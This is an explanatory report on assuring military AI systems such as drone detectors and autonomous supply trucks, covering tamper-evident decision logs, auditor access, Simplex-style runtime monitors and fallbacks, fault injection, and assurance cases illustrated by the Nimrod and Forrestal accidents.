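The European Union's AI Act will require logs from high-risk civilian systems, but it exempts purely military ones. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) reports that a draft European standard on logging was open for comment until 20 August 2026 and that the logging requirement now starts in December 2027. The Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, compared with ten years for technical documents. Six months is too short for a military inquiry; the British board investigating the Tornado shot down in March 2003 did not report until the following year.

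### The flight recorder as a model

Aviation solved a similar problem with the flight recorder. A typical modern recorder stores 1,024 measurements of 12 bits each second and keeps at least the last 25 hours, or about 138 megabytes. Images take far more space. An uncompressed colour frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels is 6.2 megabytes, so a camera at 25 frames a second produces 560 gigabytes an hour.

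The army could store compressed video throughout, and exact frames only where they matter most. With the detector's middle setting and 1,000 objects an hour, there are about 14 alerts:

| Record | Calculation | Gigabytes per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed video | 1 megabyte a second | 3.6 |
| Exact frames for two seconds around each alert | 14 × 50 × 6.2 megabytes | 4.4 |
| One exact frame every ten seconds | 360 × 6.2 megabytes | 2.2 |
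| All scores | 500 a second, 100 bytes each | 0.2 |
| Recording of the analyst's screen | 0.25 megabytes a second | 0.9 |
| Total | | 11.3 |

Ten drones that each fly eight hours a day would produce about 0.9 terabytes daily, or 165 terabytes in six months. That fits on nine 20-terabyte disks, not counting backups. The uncompressed video would need about 8,200 terabytes. Recordings of strikes and complaints can be kept for years at little extra cost.

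The log includes a frame every ten seconds because a missed vehicle triggers no alert. If the army stored exact frames only around alerts, it would have none of the detector's misses, which are the main gap in any log. People can label a sample of the regular frames afterwards to estimate how many vehicles the detector overlooks in service.

A design that needs less storage would feed the detector compressed video, so that the stored video is the detector's exact input. But compression can blur small vehicles, so the trials would also have to use compressed video.

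Investigators trust a flight recorder largely because the airline does not control it. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) contrasts this device, which the manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens, with a log that an operator keeps on its own computers. An army that investigates its own strike from its own files has difficulty convincing others because it, too, controls the evidence.

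Hashes, or digital fingerprints, can make later changes to the log visible. Each new record includes the fingerprint of the one before, so changing one record breaks the chain from that point on. But someone who controls the entire log could recalculate the whole chain. To guard against that, the drone can send its latest fingerprint every second to an office outside the operator's command, such as the military inspectorate. At 32 bytes each, the fingerprints add up to 115 kilobytes an hour, and they reveal nothing about the images.

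Fingerprints do not prove that the original record was accurate. A security chip that the operator did not program can confirm which software wrote the log, but it can't detect mud on the lens. The exact frames on board may also be lost if the drone crashes, so the drone should send the compressed video and scores to the ground by radio during the flight. The files on the drone need encryption in case an enemy finds them.

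Analysts may reasonably dislike having every click recorded. Pilots had the same worry about cockpit voice recorders, and international aviation rules restrict the use of those recordings outside accident investigations. A similar rule would make analysts less likely to work around the system.

### Getting access to the system

An auditor needs three kinds of access to run all of these checks, and Owotogbe and colleagues name each one. *Black-box* access means submitting images and seeing the results, which is enough for most behaviour tests. *White-box* access adds the model's learned parameters and intermediate calculations, which many heat maps and mathematical proofs require. *Outside-the-box* access covers the training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results. Owotogbe and colleagues also drew up 44 requirements for robustness audits from the research literature and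 a survey of 128 practitioners. More than 80% of the ratings were favourable, but nobody has yet evaluated the requirements in real audits.

After an accident, investigators with only black-box access often depend on the supplier's voluntary cooperation for lasting evidence, according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), and may examine only an approximation of the system that failed. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, call the supplier's advantage "audit asymmetry". They want the state to own the logs, decide when a model changes, and have the right to return to an earlier version. Their proposal has not been tested. It would also leave the records with the armed forces, whose conduct may be under investigation, so it needs the outside copy of the fingerprints.

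Suppliers have good reasons to resist handing over a model's weights. A rival could use them to copy years of work, and an enemy could use them to design printed patterns meant to fool the model, as Woo and Lee did with full knowledge of their detector. The army, in turn, may not want to give the supplier its private test footage, which shows what its sensors can see and which vehicles interest it.

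Cleared auditors in a government building can deal with both problems. The supplier brings the model, the auditors bring the images, and neither side takes the other's material away. The closest working example is probably at NGA, which in 2024 started a pilot to accredit computer vision models by evaluating how their developers build and test them (NGA, 2024). By May 2026 it was inviting companies into a 90-day accreditation process (ISS Tracker, *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*, 2026). Accredited models count as vetted for operational use, which gives companies a commercial reason to apply. Sound development methods do not prove that a detector works in a particular country, so an army would still need its own trials.

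The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, has a key role in a voluntary American programme for testing AI models. Its deputy director wants access to "all" models but did not say which companies are taking part, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Because the programme is voluntary, companies can avoid an audit by not joining.

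A *zero-knowledge proof* would require less trust. It lets a supplier prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. The supplier first publishes a fingerprint of the approved model, then runs the model on a test image and produces a proof that the approved model gave the result. The auditor can check the proof without seeing any of the fitted numbers. Formally, the supplier proves that it knows secret fitted numbers *w* for which C(*x*, *w*) = *y*, where C is the calculation, *x* the image and *y* the result.

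Such proofs would prevent a supplier from secretly using a better model for the audit than the approved one. But they do not show that the approved model performs well, or that the drones in the field are running it. A further problem for military use is that the supplier needs the image to make the proof, so the method hides the model from the auditor but lets the supplier see the test footage. Hiding both requires other techniques, such as sealed computer chips or calculations that two parties carry out together without showing each other their data.

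Researchers have tried the proofs mainly on modest models. Scaramuzza and colleagues built their system around an audit of financial risk models and measured its overhead on small data tables and a compact image network. They recommend full proofs for audits on request, and less demanding methods, such as proving a random sample of results, for a continuous stream. A drone that processes 25 frames a second would call for the less demanding methods. No comparable work on a military detector appears to be public.

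If a detector runs on the drone itself, the army already has the file containing the model's weights, because the supplier had to deliver it. If an auditor can't open that file, the contract is usually the reason. A ministry can ask for access to the model, the training data and the developer's test results before it buys, while suppliers are still competing for the order, and can name the security-cleared people who will use that access. After delivery, it would have to pay for the same rights or do without them.

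## Designing the system to fail safely

An audit can reveal many, but not all, of the drone detector's weaknesses, so engineers also decide in advance what a system should do when part of it fails or when it meets untested conditions. Railway engineers have an easier task because a stationary train does little harm. They design the brakes to come on if an air pipe leaks. But a missile ten seconds from impact cannot stop, and a warship that switches off its guns during an attack endangers its own crew.

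### Choosing the safe state

Designers mostly choose among five responses:

| Response | Where it works | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | A battery with no attack under way | Missiles are already on their way |
| Return or circle | A drone with fuel and a reliable position | The route home crosses friendly air defences |
| Self-neutralise | Mines and missiles | Debris falls on people, or the device only looks dead |
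| Hand over to a person | Slow decisions with a working link | The person has no time to understand the situation |
| Continue with reduced functions | Systems that other people depend on | Nobody notices the reduction |

Developers rely heavily on people to handle failures. In a survey reported in *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), 30% of respondents said they handled violations and errors by notifying an operator, and 20% by handing over control. But if an operator needs eight seconds to take over the supply truck at 30 km/h, the truck will travel 67 metres first, so it must be able to do something safe on its own until then.

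Self-neutralising weapons have had numerical limits for decades. Under a 1996 protocol to the UN weapons convention, at least 90% of the anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter must destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup must disable most of the rest, so that no more than one in 1,000 of the original mines still works as a mine after 120 days. Up to a tenth of the mines may still contain explosive that somebody has to clear. *MIL-STD-1316E*, an older version of the US military's safety standard for fuzes, similarly requires the firing energy in electrically fired warheads to drain away within 30 minutes of a fuze failure or the end of the fuze's armed life.

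The right response to a failure can change during a mission. A loitering munition, for example, is a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. On the launcher, the safe state is an unpowered warhead. During the search, the drone can climb and circle without attacking, then ditch on empty ground when its fuel runs low. Early in the dive it can still pull up, and for a few seconds after that it can steer towards a spot the commander chose in advance. In the last second it has no safe state, so the designers have to make the earlier checks good enough.

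The UK's Ministry of Defence lets each project choose whether a system should "fail safe" or "fail operational" (keep working after a fault). Its directive JSP 936 calls for careful consideration of this choice where an enemy could push the AI outside its operational design domain (ODD).

### A learned driver, a monitor, a switch and a fallback

A system must be able to reach its safe state without help from the part that failed. Engineers often use the *Simplex architecture* for this. They originally proposed it for trying out new controllers on safety-critical machines, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). On the supply truck it would work like this:

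1. The learned driving software proposes a speed and direction from the camera images.
2. A run-time monitor, a much simpler program with its own distance sensor, calculates whether the truck could still stop in time after following that proposal for another moment.
3. If it could, a switch passes the proposal to the wheels and brakes.
4. If it could not, the switch gives control to the fallback, which only brakes.

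The monitor has to act before the truck breaks any rule. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, illustrate this with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid doing so. For the truck, assume that the monitor and brakes take 0.2 seconds to react and that the truck then slows by 2.8 metres per second every second:

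- Distance needed = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)
- On dry gravel at 30 km/h: 8.3 × 0.2 + 8.3² ÷ (2 × 2.8) = 14 metres
- On wet gravel with half the braking: 8.3 × 0.2 + 8.3² ÷ (2 × 1.4) = 26 metres

A monitor set for dry gravel would brake 12 metres too late on a wet road. If it were set for wet gravel, the truck could follow soldiers 15 metres ahead, but at no more than about 22 km/h.

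The fallback can be much less capable than the software it replaces, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a complex flight controller and a simpler one, based on the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the earlier design's limits. Engineers can verify the simple parts without understanding the complex one, and Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers need not repeat this work when the complex part changes. This is a considerable advantage for software that is updated monthly. But Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with a monitor.

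Monitors of this kind have already saved pilots. In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Then an automatic system that predicts collisions with the ground rolled the wings level and pulled the jet up.

A newer design reduces the pilot's authority gradually instead of switching it off. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of it on a modified F-16 over five flights in September 2024. The pilot tried to break through a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet and the edge of a permitted area. The system passed all 14 test points, although the forces on the aircraft briefly exceeded their limit by fractions of a g. A person was flying, so the trial does not show how well the system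 would handle an AI pilot's mistakes. The system's guarantees also depend on a simplified model of the aircraft, much as the truck's depend on the assumed braking.

Designers must also decide when the main controller gets control back. A *latched* fallback keeps control until a stated release condition is met, such as an operator's approval, while an unlatched one returns control as soon as the danger has passed. Unlatched systems interrupt the mission less, but they can switch back and forth. In the F-16 tests, which blended the two sources of commands, the jet bobbed gently near the altitude limits as the pilot kept pushing. For a truck that has just braked for a person, latching seems better.

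### Limits that a simple monitor can enforce

An autonomous truck can keep a safe distance from everyone and still drive to the wrong village. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) injected random faults into a simulated vehicle's high-level commands and found that monitoring the vehicle's immediate safety was not enough to keep the mission correct. To fix this, the framework also checks the commands themselves.

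This problem is harder for weapons. A monitor that could reliably tell a bus from a personnel carrier would have to be another learned detector, with many of the same weaknesses. A simple monitor can enforce limits on area and time because it needs only a position and a clock, but it can enforce limits on target type only through things it can measure, such as speed, length or heat. A rule against attacking anything shorter than five metres would protect pedestrians and most cars, but not buses.

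Even a limit on where a drone may fly needs a margin. Suppose it must stay inside a square 10 km wide. Flying at 50 metres per second and banking at 30 degrees, it needs about 440 metres to turn parallel to the boundary, and a one-second delay adds 50 metres. If jamming blocks satellite navigation and its position estimate drifts by 50 metres a minute, 20 minutes adds another 1,000 metres. The drone must then start turning almost 1.5 km before the boundary, which leaves it about half the original area.

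Time limits are easier to enforce because an enemy can't jam a clock inside the weapon. A loitering munition that may attack only between 14:00 and 14:30 can lock its warhead at 14:30 without receiving any signal.

### Losing contact

The truck brakes if it receives no signal for one second, and its stopping requirement allows for one lost message in five. Suppose the vehicle behind it sends five messages a second and the losses are random. Five in a row would go missing nearly five times an hour, and the truck would brake each time. At ten messages a second, ten in a row would go missing only about once in 340 hours. Sending messages more often would therefore remove most of the false stops without making the truck wait longer before braking. But hills and jammers cause losses in bursts, so the army still needs trials on real roads.

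The truck must also detect that it has lost contact. A faulty receiver might keep repeating the last message it received, and the truck would carry on as if it were still in contact with the operator. Numbering each message lets the truck reject repeats.

A complete requirement might read:

*If the truck receives no new message for 1 second, it shall brake to a halt and stay there until an operator releases it. Before departure, the convoy commander may instead select "follow", in which the truck continues behind the vehicle ahead at up to 15 km/h for 2 minutes and then halts. No one shall walk near a truck in "follow" mode.*

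The second mode is for roads where the commander fears an ambush more than a collision. The air defence battery needs a similar rule for when it must ask its operator about an aircraft but the link is down. It could hold fire on that aircraft and continue to engage objects that clearly fit the commander's advance order until that order expires.

### Rules from fuzes, nuclear weapons and test ranges

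Weapons engineers have worked with numerical safety limits for more than half a century. A fuze sets off a warhead, and its safety features stop it from doing so too early. US rules require at least two independent safety features that respond to different physical conditions, at least one of which must arise after launch has begun. Artillery shells commonly use the violent acceleration and the spin they undergo in the barrel. A shell that falls off a lorry may get a similar jolt, but it will not spin thousands of times a minute.

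*Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington, 2024) lists the limits on fuzes arming too early that are set by the current standard, MIL-STD-1316. The nuclear limits in the table date from 1968, and the last row gives the rule that American test ranges apply to the system that ends a stray missile's flight.

| System | Failure | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fuze | Arms before launch | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Fuze | Arms before leaving the launch tube | 1 in 10,000 |
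| Fuze | Arms before reaching a safe distance | 1 in 1,000 |
| Nuclear weapon | Detonates by accident in normal conditions | 1 in a billion per weapon lifetime |
| Nuclear weapon | Detonates in a crash, fire or other accident | 1 in a million per accident |
| Flight termination | Does not work on command | 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence |

Demonstrating the first limit by testing alone would take three million fuzes, so engineers also rely on analysis. The older *MIL-STD-1316E* asks for verification by test and analysis "to the extent practical". For the analysis, engineers draw a *fault tree*, a diagram of the failures that would have to combine for the fuze to arm early, and multiply the probabilities of independent failures that must all occur.

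Redington, a US Army fuze engineer, describes a useful shortcut that avoids having to estimate how reliable complicated software is. The analyst assumes that the software fails every time, then checks whether the other safeguards still meet the limit. If those safeguards are two independent mechanical locks that each fail once in 1,000 times, the chance that all three fail is 1 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

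Nuclear engineers call their version of the problem "always/never", because the weapon must always work when the president orders its use and never otherwise. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes how a B-52 carrying two nuclear bombs broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961. The break-up and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one of the bombs, and only a low-voltage switch kept the firing signal from reaching the explosives. Between 1961 and 1981, 25 switches of that general type operated when they should not have, because of faulty equipment or human error.

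Engineers at Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, concluded that there had been too few accidents to calculate a meaningful probability, so they started burning and crushing components instead. They found that circuit boards melted into unexpected connections and that impacts forced switches closed. Their new design put the detonators behind barriers that only a *strong link* could open. A strong link is a switch that responds to one complicated signal, which the weapon does not store and an accident is extremely unlikely to reproduce. They also added a *weak link*, a part the weapon cannot detonate without, which fails in a fire before the barriers do.

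The military was slow to adopt such safeguards. In the late 1950s the Army objected to an earlier proposal, arguing that an extra switch could stop a missile warhead from working when needed. As late as 1990, shortly before the Drell panel's report, only half of the American stockpile had the new design.

Test ranges have the opposite problem from fuze designers, because their safety system must act. It has to work independently of the missile's other systems, and no single fault may disable it or set it off in a way that endangers people. Most ranges accept a delay of a quarter of a second between command and action. Demonstrating the required reliability directly would take 2,995 terminations without a failure. Ranges instead accept component tests, checks of the whole system before flight, and compliance with detailed design rules.

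### What carries over to software that learns

Designers can use the fuze engineers' shortcut almost unchanged. For the loitering munition, they can assume that the learned detector will eventually mark a friendly base as a target and put two simple locks between the detector and the warhead, one that opens only inside the permitted area and another that opens only during the permitted half-hour. The army can then claim a very low probability of an attack outside those limits without proving anything about the detector.

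The strong link suggests that a weapon should be able to use force only after receiving a deliberate, complicated signal, not just because no stop command has arrived. Designers can imitate the weak link by powering the firing circuit through the monitor, so that the weapon can't fire if the monitor loses power. They can also copy the ranges' practice of having safety officials, rather than the missile's developers, operate the controls that end a flight.

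But fuze and nuclear safeguards mainly protect people when nobody wants an explosion. The learned detector makes its most dangerous mistakes after the commander has authorised an attack and the fuze has armed correctly. If a bus drives through the permitted area during the permitted half-hour, both locks are already open, so the one-in-a-million figure does not apply to the passengers, and only the detector and any human check protect them.

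The engineers at Sandia could also choose a material with a known melting point, but nobody knows at what point a neural network will stop recognising buses. Fuze review boards expect to understand exactly how a device works, with "no secret sauce", as Redington puts it, although no supplier can explain a learned detector in that much detail. The U.S. Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) warns programme offices that they may need special architectures if they use learned functions for safety-critical tasks.

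Range rules depend on the safety crew being able to keep people out of the area where debris will fall, and a commander can't do that over an enemy town.

### When safeguards fail together

Suppose the truck has two safeguards, a stop command by radio and an emergency brake with its own sensor, and each fails on one mission in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on one mission in a million. Engineers call a single event that defeats both a *common-cause failure*. If 5% of each safeguard's failures have a shared cause, the calculation becomes:

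- Shared failures: 5% × 1/1,000 = 50 in a million
- Separate failures that coincide: (95% × 1/1,000)² = 0.9 in a million
- Both safeguards fail: about 51 missions in a million

This rate is about 50 times what it would be if the safeguards failed independently, and shared causes account for almost all of it. Even if only 1% of failures were shared, both safeguards would fail on 11 missions in a million.

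A third safeguard with the same weakness would reduce joint failures only from 51 to 50 in a million missions, whereas three independent safeguards would fail together once in a billion. Improving the two existing safeguards instead would be expensive. With 5% of failures shared, each could fail only once in 50,000 missions for the joint failure rate to fall to about one in a million. Showing that for one safeguard would take about 150,000 trials.

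The cheaper approach is to remove shared causes. According to *GURU* (2026), the main worry with digital controls in nuclear power plants is a software fault present in every identical copy, and designers defend against it by using different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) similarly argues that, for learned components, using different algorithms or types of sensor reduces the failures that copies would share. Two cameras with the same detector will probably both miss a soldier in an unfamiliar uniform. A camera and a radar are less likely to both miss the soldier, although mud may cover both if they are side by side on the bumper.

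Fuze reviewers do not count velocity and acceleration as different, because the same motion produces both. An advisory body could likewise ask the truck's designers to list everything the two safeguards share, including the battery, the computer, the clock, the supplier, the mechanic and the weather. Each item is a possible cause of failure that the designers can remove or test, although the list won't produce an exact percentage.

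### The cost of caution

A monitor can also abort safe missions. Suppose one mission in 1,000 is hazardous, and the monitor aborts 99% of hazardous missions and 2% of safe ones. In 100,000 missions, it would abort 99 of the 100 hazardous ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 safe ones, or about 20 safe missions for each hazardous one.

Engineers can usually adjust this. Three settings of the same monitor might perform as follows (the figures are invented):

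| Setting | Hazardous missions aborted, out of 100 | Safe missions aborted, out of 99,900 | Safe aborts per hazardous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 99 | 1,998 | 20 |
| Middle | 95 | 500 | 5 |
| Strict | 80 | 100 | 1.2 |

The last column is a poor guide to the best setting because it averages over hazards that take very different numbers of safe missions to catch. Moving from strict to middle catches 15 more hazards but gives up 400 more safe missions, or about 27 per hazard. Moving from middle to sensitive catches only four more hazards and gives up about 1,500 more safe missions, or 375 per hazard. A commander who would give up to 100 safe missions to prevent one accident should therefore choose the middle setting.

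The consequences of an abort depend on the safe state. A surveillance drone that returns early wastes some fuel, but one halted truck can delay a whole convoy. If each truck has a 2% chance of stopping falsely on a trip, a convoy of 20 has a 33% chance of at least one false stop per trip. Reducing that to 5% requires each truck to stop falsely on no more than about one trip in 390.

The monitor has to be far more accurate than that on each individual check. If it checks for danger ten times a second during a one-hour trip, it makes 36,000 checks. To keep the chance of a false stop during the trip to 2%, it can raise a false alarm only about once in 1.8 million checks, if the errors are independent. Designers can reduce false stops by requiring three readings of danger in a row before the truck brakes, but at ten readings a second this delays braking by 0.2 seconds, or 1.7 metres at full speed.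 They can also have the truck slow down after a doubtful reading and stop only after a clear sign of danger.

False stops can eventually make a system less safe, because drivers who have sat behind a halted truck five times in a week will look for the switch that turns the monitor off. Hobbs and colleagues list freedom from nuisance interventions among the properties such a system should have. A limit on false stops therefore belongs in the safety requirements as well as the performance requirements.

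### When the enemy triggers the safe state

Soldiers have a strong objection to fail-safe design, which is that an enemy can exploit it. If a truck halts whenever it loses its radio link, an enemy with a cheap jammer can stop a convoy at an ambush site. If a weapon holds fire whenever its sensor data are ambiguous, the enemy will create ambiguity to keep it from firing.

The usual safety calculations treat a monitor's mistakes as random, but an enemy chooses when and where to cause them. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a study of learned control in mobile phone networks, observes that the safety guarantees known to its authors assume the monitor's errors are either zero or random. Deliberately corrupting the monitor's inputs breaks that assumption. A false-stop rate of 2% in peacetime could rise to nearly 100% on a critical road that an enemy targets.

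A predictable fallback can also help the enemy capture the system. In December 2011 Iran obtained an American RQ-170 surveillance drone largely intact. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that Iran had jammed the control link so that the drone switched to autopilot, then fed it false satellite positions so that it landed in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction, and the public evidence doesn't establish which account is correct. Still, a drone that relies on satellite navigation alone to fly home after losing contact is vulnerable to false position signals.

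Designers can remove some of the enemy's opportunities to trigger or exploit a fail-safe. A fixed air base can connect its operators to the battery by buried cable, which a radio jammer can't affect. A truck can measure its speed at the wheels, and a drone can check its satellite position against its motion sensors. Coded messages prevent an enemy from forging a stop command, although noise can still block a real one. Drones that choose among several routes home are harder to ambush than those that always fly straight back.

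They can also choose a safe state that gives the enemy little advantage. A jammed surveillance drone can keep filming and deliver the video when it lands. The truck's "follow" mode keeps it moving through two minutes of jamming. At 15 km/h it covers 500 metres in that time, which may be enough to escape a small ambush.

These measures do not help a weapon that must contact a person before each attack. If jamming prevents 30% of its attacks, the army needs about 43% more sorties for the same effect. Letting the weapon attack without contact avoids this problem but puts nearby civilians and friendly troops at risk. An enemy can also exploit that choice by using decoys or driving past a school. An advance order with limits on area, time and target type is a reasonable compromise over open sea or an empty desert, but a poor one in a city, where the facts behind the order can change within minutes.

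The objection is strongest for defences under attack. If a ship's gun shut down when jammed, an attacker could disable it by jamming it, so the gun should probably continue with reduced functions, perhaps firing only at fast objects heading straight for the ship. That rule needs only range and speed, which a simple radar can measure without the learned classifier.

### Breaking the system on purpose

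Engineers test fail-safe requirements by *fault injection*, deliberately causing a fault and observing how the system responds. The UK's Ministry of Defence makes part of this compulsory by requiring projects to demonstrate that the AI behaves safely when it receives inputs from outside its operational design domain. It also recommends that risk analyses cover hostile environments as well as benign ones.

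For the truck and the drone, the tests might look like this:

| Requirement | Fault to inject | The system passes if |
|---|---|---|
| The truck avoids collisions whatever its driving software does | Replace the software with a program that always demands full speed | The truck stops before every obstacle |
| The truck notices a lost link | Cut the radio, then replay old messages | It starts braking after 1 second in both cases |
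| A broken monitor leads to a stop | Freeze the monitor's computer, flip single bits in its memory and lower its voltage | The brakes come on |
| One cause does not defeat both safeguards | Disconnect the main battery, then cover every sensor with mud | At least one safeguard stops the truck |
| The fallback does not create a new danger | Trigger it on a wet bend with another truck close behind | The truck stays upright and the one behind stops in time |
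| The drone stays in its area | Feed it satellite positions that drift slowly away from the truth | It detects the mismatch and turns back before the boundary |
| False stops are rare | None | About 1,170 ordinary truck trips pass without a false stop |

The monitor is supposed to work with any driving software, so the first test checks whether it works with the worst software the testers can write.

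As with other trials, each fault needs enough repetitions, such as 59 for a 5% limit on failures. Faults also occur together, and ten faults make 45 pairs. Testing each fault alone and each pair 59 times takes 3,245 runs. That is too many for a track, but a test bench doing one run a minute would finish in about 54 hours. Testers should vary the moment of the fault, because a computer that freezes halfway through a braking command may behave differently from one that freezes on a straight road.

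Fault injection shows how well the system responds to a fault, but not how often the fault will occur. It also covers only the faults that somebody thought of. Redington recalls certified components that failed because someone had marked them "pass". Testers should therefore give some of the work to people who did not design the system, including mechanics and electronic warfare specialists.

Finally, a monitor that seldom acts can be broken for months before anyone finds out. Suppose it fails once in 10,000 hours of use on average, and the truck drives 2,000 hours a year. If the army checks the monitor once a year, it will be broken for about 10% of the driving time. If the crew checks it after every eight hours of driving, the figure falls to about 0.04%. The daily check can be a small fault injection in which someone holds a board in front of each truck's sensor before the convoy leaves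 and sees whether the brakes come on.

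## Reviewing the evidence, approving the system and keeping approval valid

The supply truck's file now holds a hazard analysis, records of thousands of timed stops, a software audit and the fault-injection results. An official with one morning to decide whether to send the truck to war can't read all of that. Somebody has to explain why the evidence justifies approval, and somebody else has to look for weaknesses in that explanation.

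### Building an assurance case

Engineers set out the explanation in an assurance case. It consists of a claim, an argument for the claim, the evidence behind the argument and the assumptions that have to hold. Kapusta and colleagues propose one top-level claim for every military AI system, which is roughly that it will do its job within its defined scope without unacceptable risk. Nobody can check a claim that broad directly, so engineers divide it into smaller ones. One of the truck's might look like this:

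| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | After the operator presses the stop button, a truck at up to 30 km/h stops short of a soldier standing 25 metres ahead in at least 99% of attempts |
| Argument | The truck stops within 4 seconds, during which it travels about 21 metres |
| Evidence | 3,588 timed stops without a failure, 299 in each of 12 conditions |
| Assumptions | Soldiers stay at least 25 metres ahead, and trucks in service brake as well as the test trucks |
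| Doubt | All the test trucks had new brake pads |

Engineers call this kind of doubt a *defeater*, because it can defeat the argument even if all the evidence is accurate. Suppose worn pads reduce braking by a fifth. After the same one-second reaction, the truck brakes for 3.75 seconds instead of 3, so it exceeds the 4-second limit. It also travels 24 metres, which leaves the soldier one metre of margin instead of four. The army could limit trucks with worn pads to 24 km/h, so that they again stop in 4 seconds, or have mechanics replace the pads sooner. Either remedy adds a condition that people in the convoy must keep meeting.

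*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes a similar weak point in an infrared camera that detects workers near a machine. The camera works only if a worker's body heat gets through the clothing, so the factory may have to restrict what people wear. In the paper's approach, the camera's supplier lists such assumptions in an assurance case for the camera, and the manufacturer of the whole machine has to show that each one holds. An army buying an infrared sensor tested on people in summer uniforms would then know to check whether it also detects people in winter coats.

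Engineers have to argue why a particular system that uses a learned classifier is acceptable, for instance because a simple monitor catches the dangerous errors. Standards for ordinary safety software work much like a checklist of approved methods, but following a checklist cannot bring a learned classifier's error rate down to the strictest targets in those standards. The most demanding level of IEC 61508 aims for one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands, whereas Adler and Klaes put typical error rates for learned classifiers between one in ten and one in 1,000, even with good practice.

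### Questions for the reviewer

Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, has warned that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. Reviewers do better to look for a way in which the truck could kill somebody even though every document in the file is correct. They might ask:

- What use does the claim cover, and does the unit receiving the truck plan to use it that way?
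- Which version of the software, on which computer, produced each result?
- Which runs did the testers discard, and why?
- Which assumptions depend on soldiers, and has anyone told them?
- What single event would defeat two safeguards at once?
- Who tried to prove the claim wrong, and how long did they have?
- Which hazards remain open, and who accepted each one?
- What would people see in service if the approval were a mistake?

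If the project team has no answer to the last question, the army won't know what to monitor.

Answering these questions takes time. A reviewer who spends half an hour on each of 100 pieces of evidence needs 50 hours, more than twice the total time the British ethics panel spent meeting in almost five years. An advisory body that reviews real cases therefore needs paid staff.

### The safety case for the Nimrod

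On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. It then exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Leaking or overflowing fuel had most probably reached a hot-air pipe near one of the tanks.

The Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the previous year. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the analysis, the ministry's project team finished it, and the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who led an independent review for the government, reported in 2009 that the case was "riddled with errors". BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and nobody had properly assessed the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft.

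Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. People who believed this had little reason to look for dangers, and writing the safety case became a paperwork exercise. But the 30-year record was partly that of a different design, because engineers had extended the hot-air system in the late 1970s and added in-flight refuelling during the Falklands War of 1982. In November 2004 a hot-air pipe burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought the incident should have been a warning, but the safety case went ahead without a proper look at the danger.

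He wanted future cases to be short, easy to understand and written largely by the people who know the system, and he suggested calling them "risk cases". In April 2010 the ministry also created a regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, which sets the rules for military flying, certifies aircraft and audits the organisations that run them. It belongs to the ministry but is separate from the teams that buy and fly the aircraft. Britain has no comparable regulator specifically for military AI. The aviation rules cover a detector built into an aircraft but not software that proposes targets at a headquarters.

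### Who decides

The US Navy set up its weapons safety board after a fire on the aircraft carrier USS Forrestal. On 29 July 1967, off Vietnam, an electrical surge fired a rocket from a fighter parked on deck. The rocket hit another aircraft's fuel tank, and the fire and exploding bombs killed 134 people. Either a disconnected cable or a safety pin should have been enough to keep the rocket from firing. But crews had started connecting the cables early to launch aircraft faster, which left only the pin, and it did not stop the rocket.

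The Navy's Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board examines whether crews can safely store, handle and fire a weapon. Programmes normally need its agreement before they field the weapon. Under MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, a named official has to accept any remaining risk. A programme manager can accept a medium risk, but only the service's top acquisition official can accept a high one, and a representative of the weapon's users has to agree.

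Autonomous weapons also go through the senior review in Directive 3000.09. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the plans. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research. The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon stays within the time and area its commander intends and that it has been tested under realistic conditions. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review for urgent military need, but not the accompanying legal review.

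A weapon can be exempt from the senior review if it is "semi-autonomous", meaning that it attacks only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Tan points out that some weapons could operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Anduril's Altius drones, for example, can reportedly find and track targets themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. If only a software setting separates the two categories, the army should treat a weapon as new when that setting changes.

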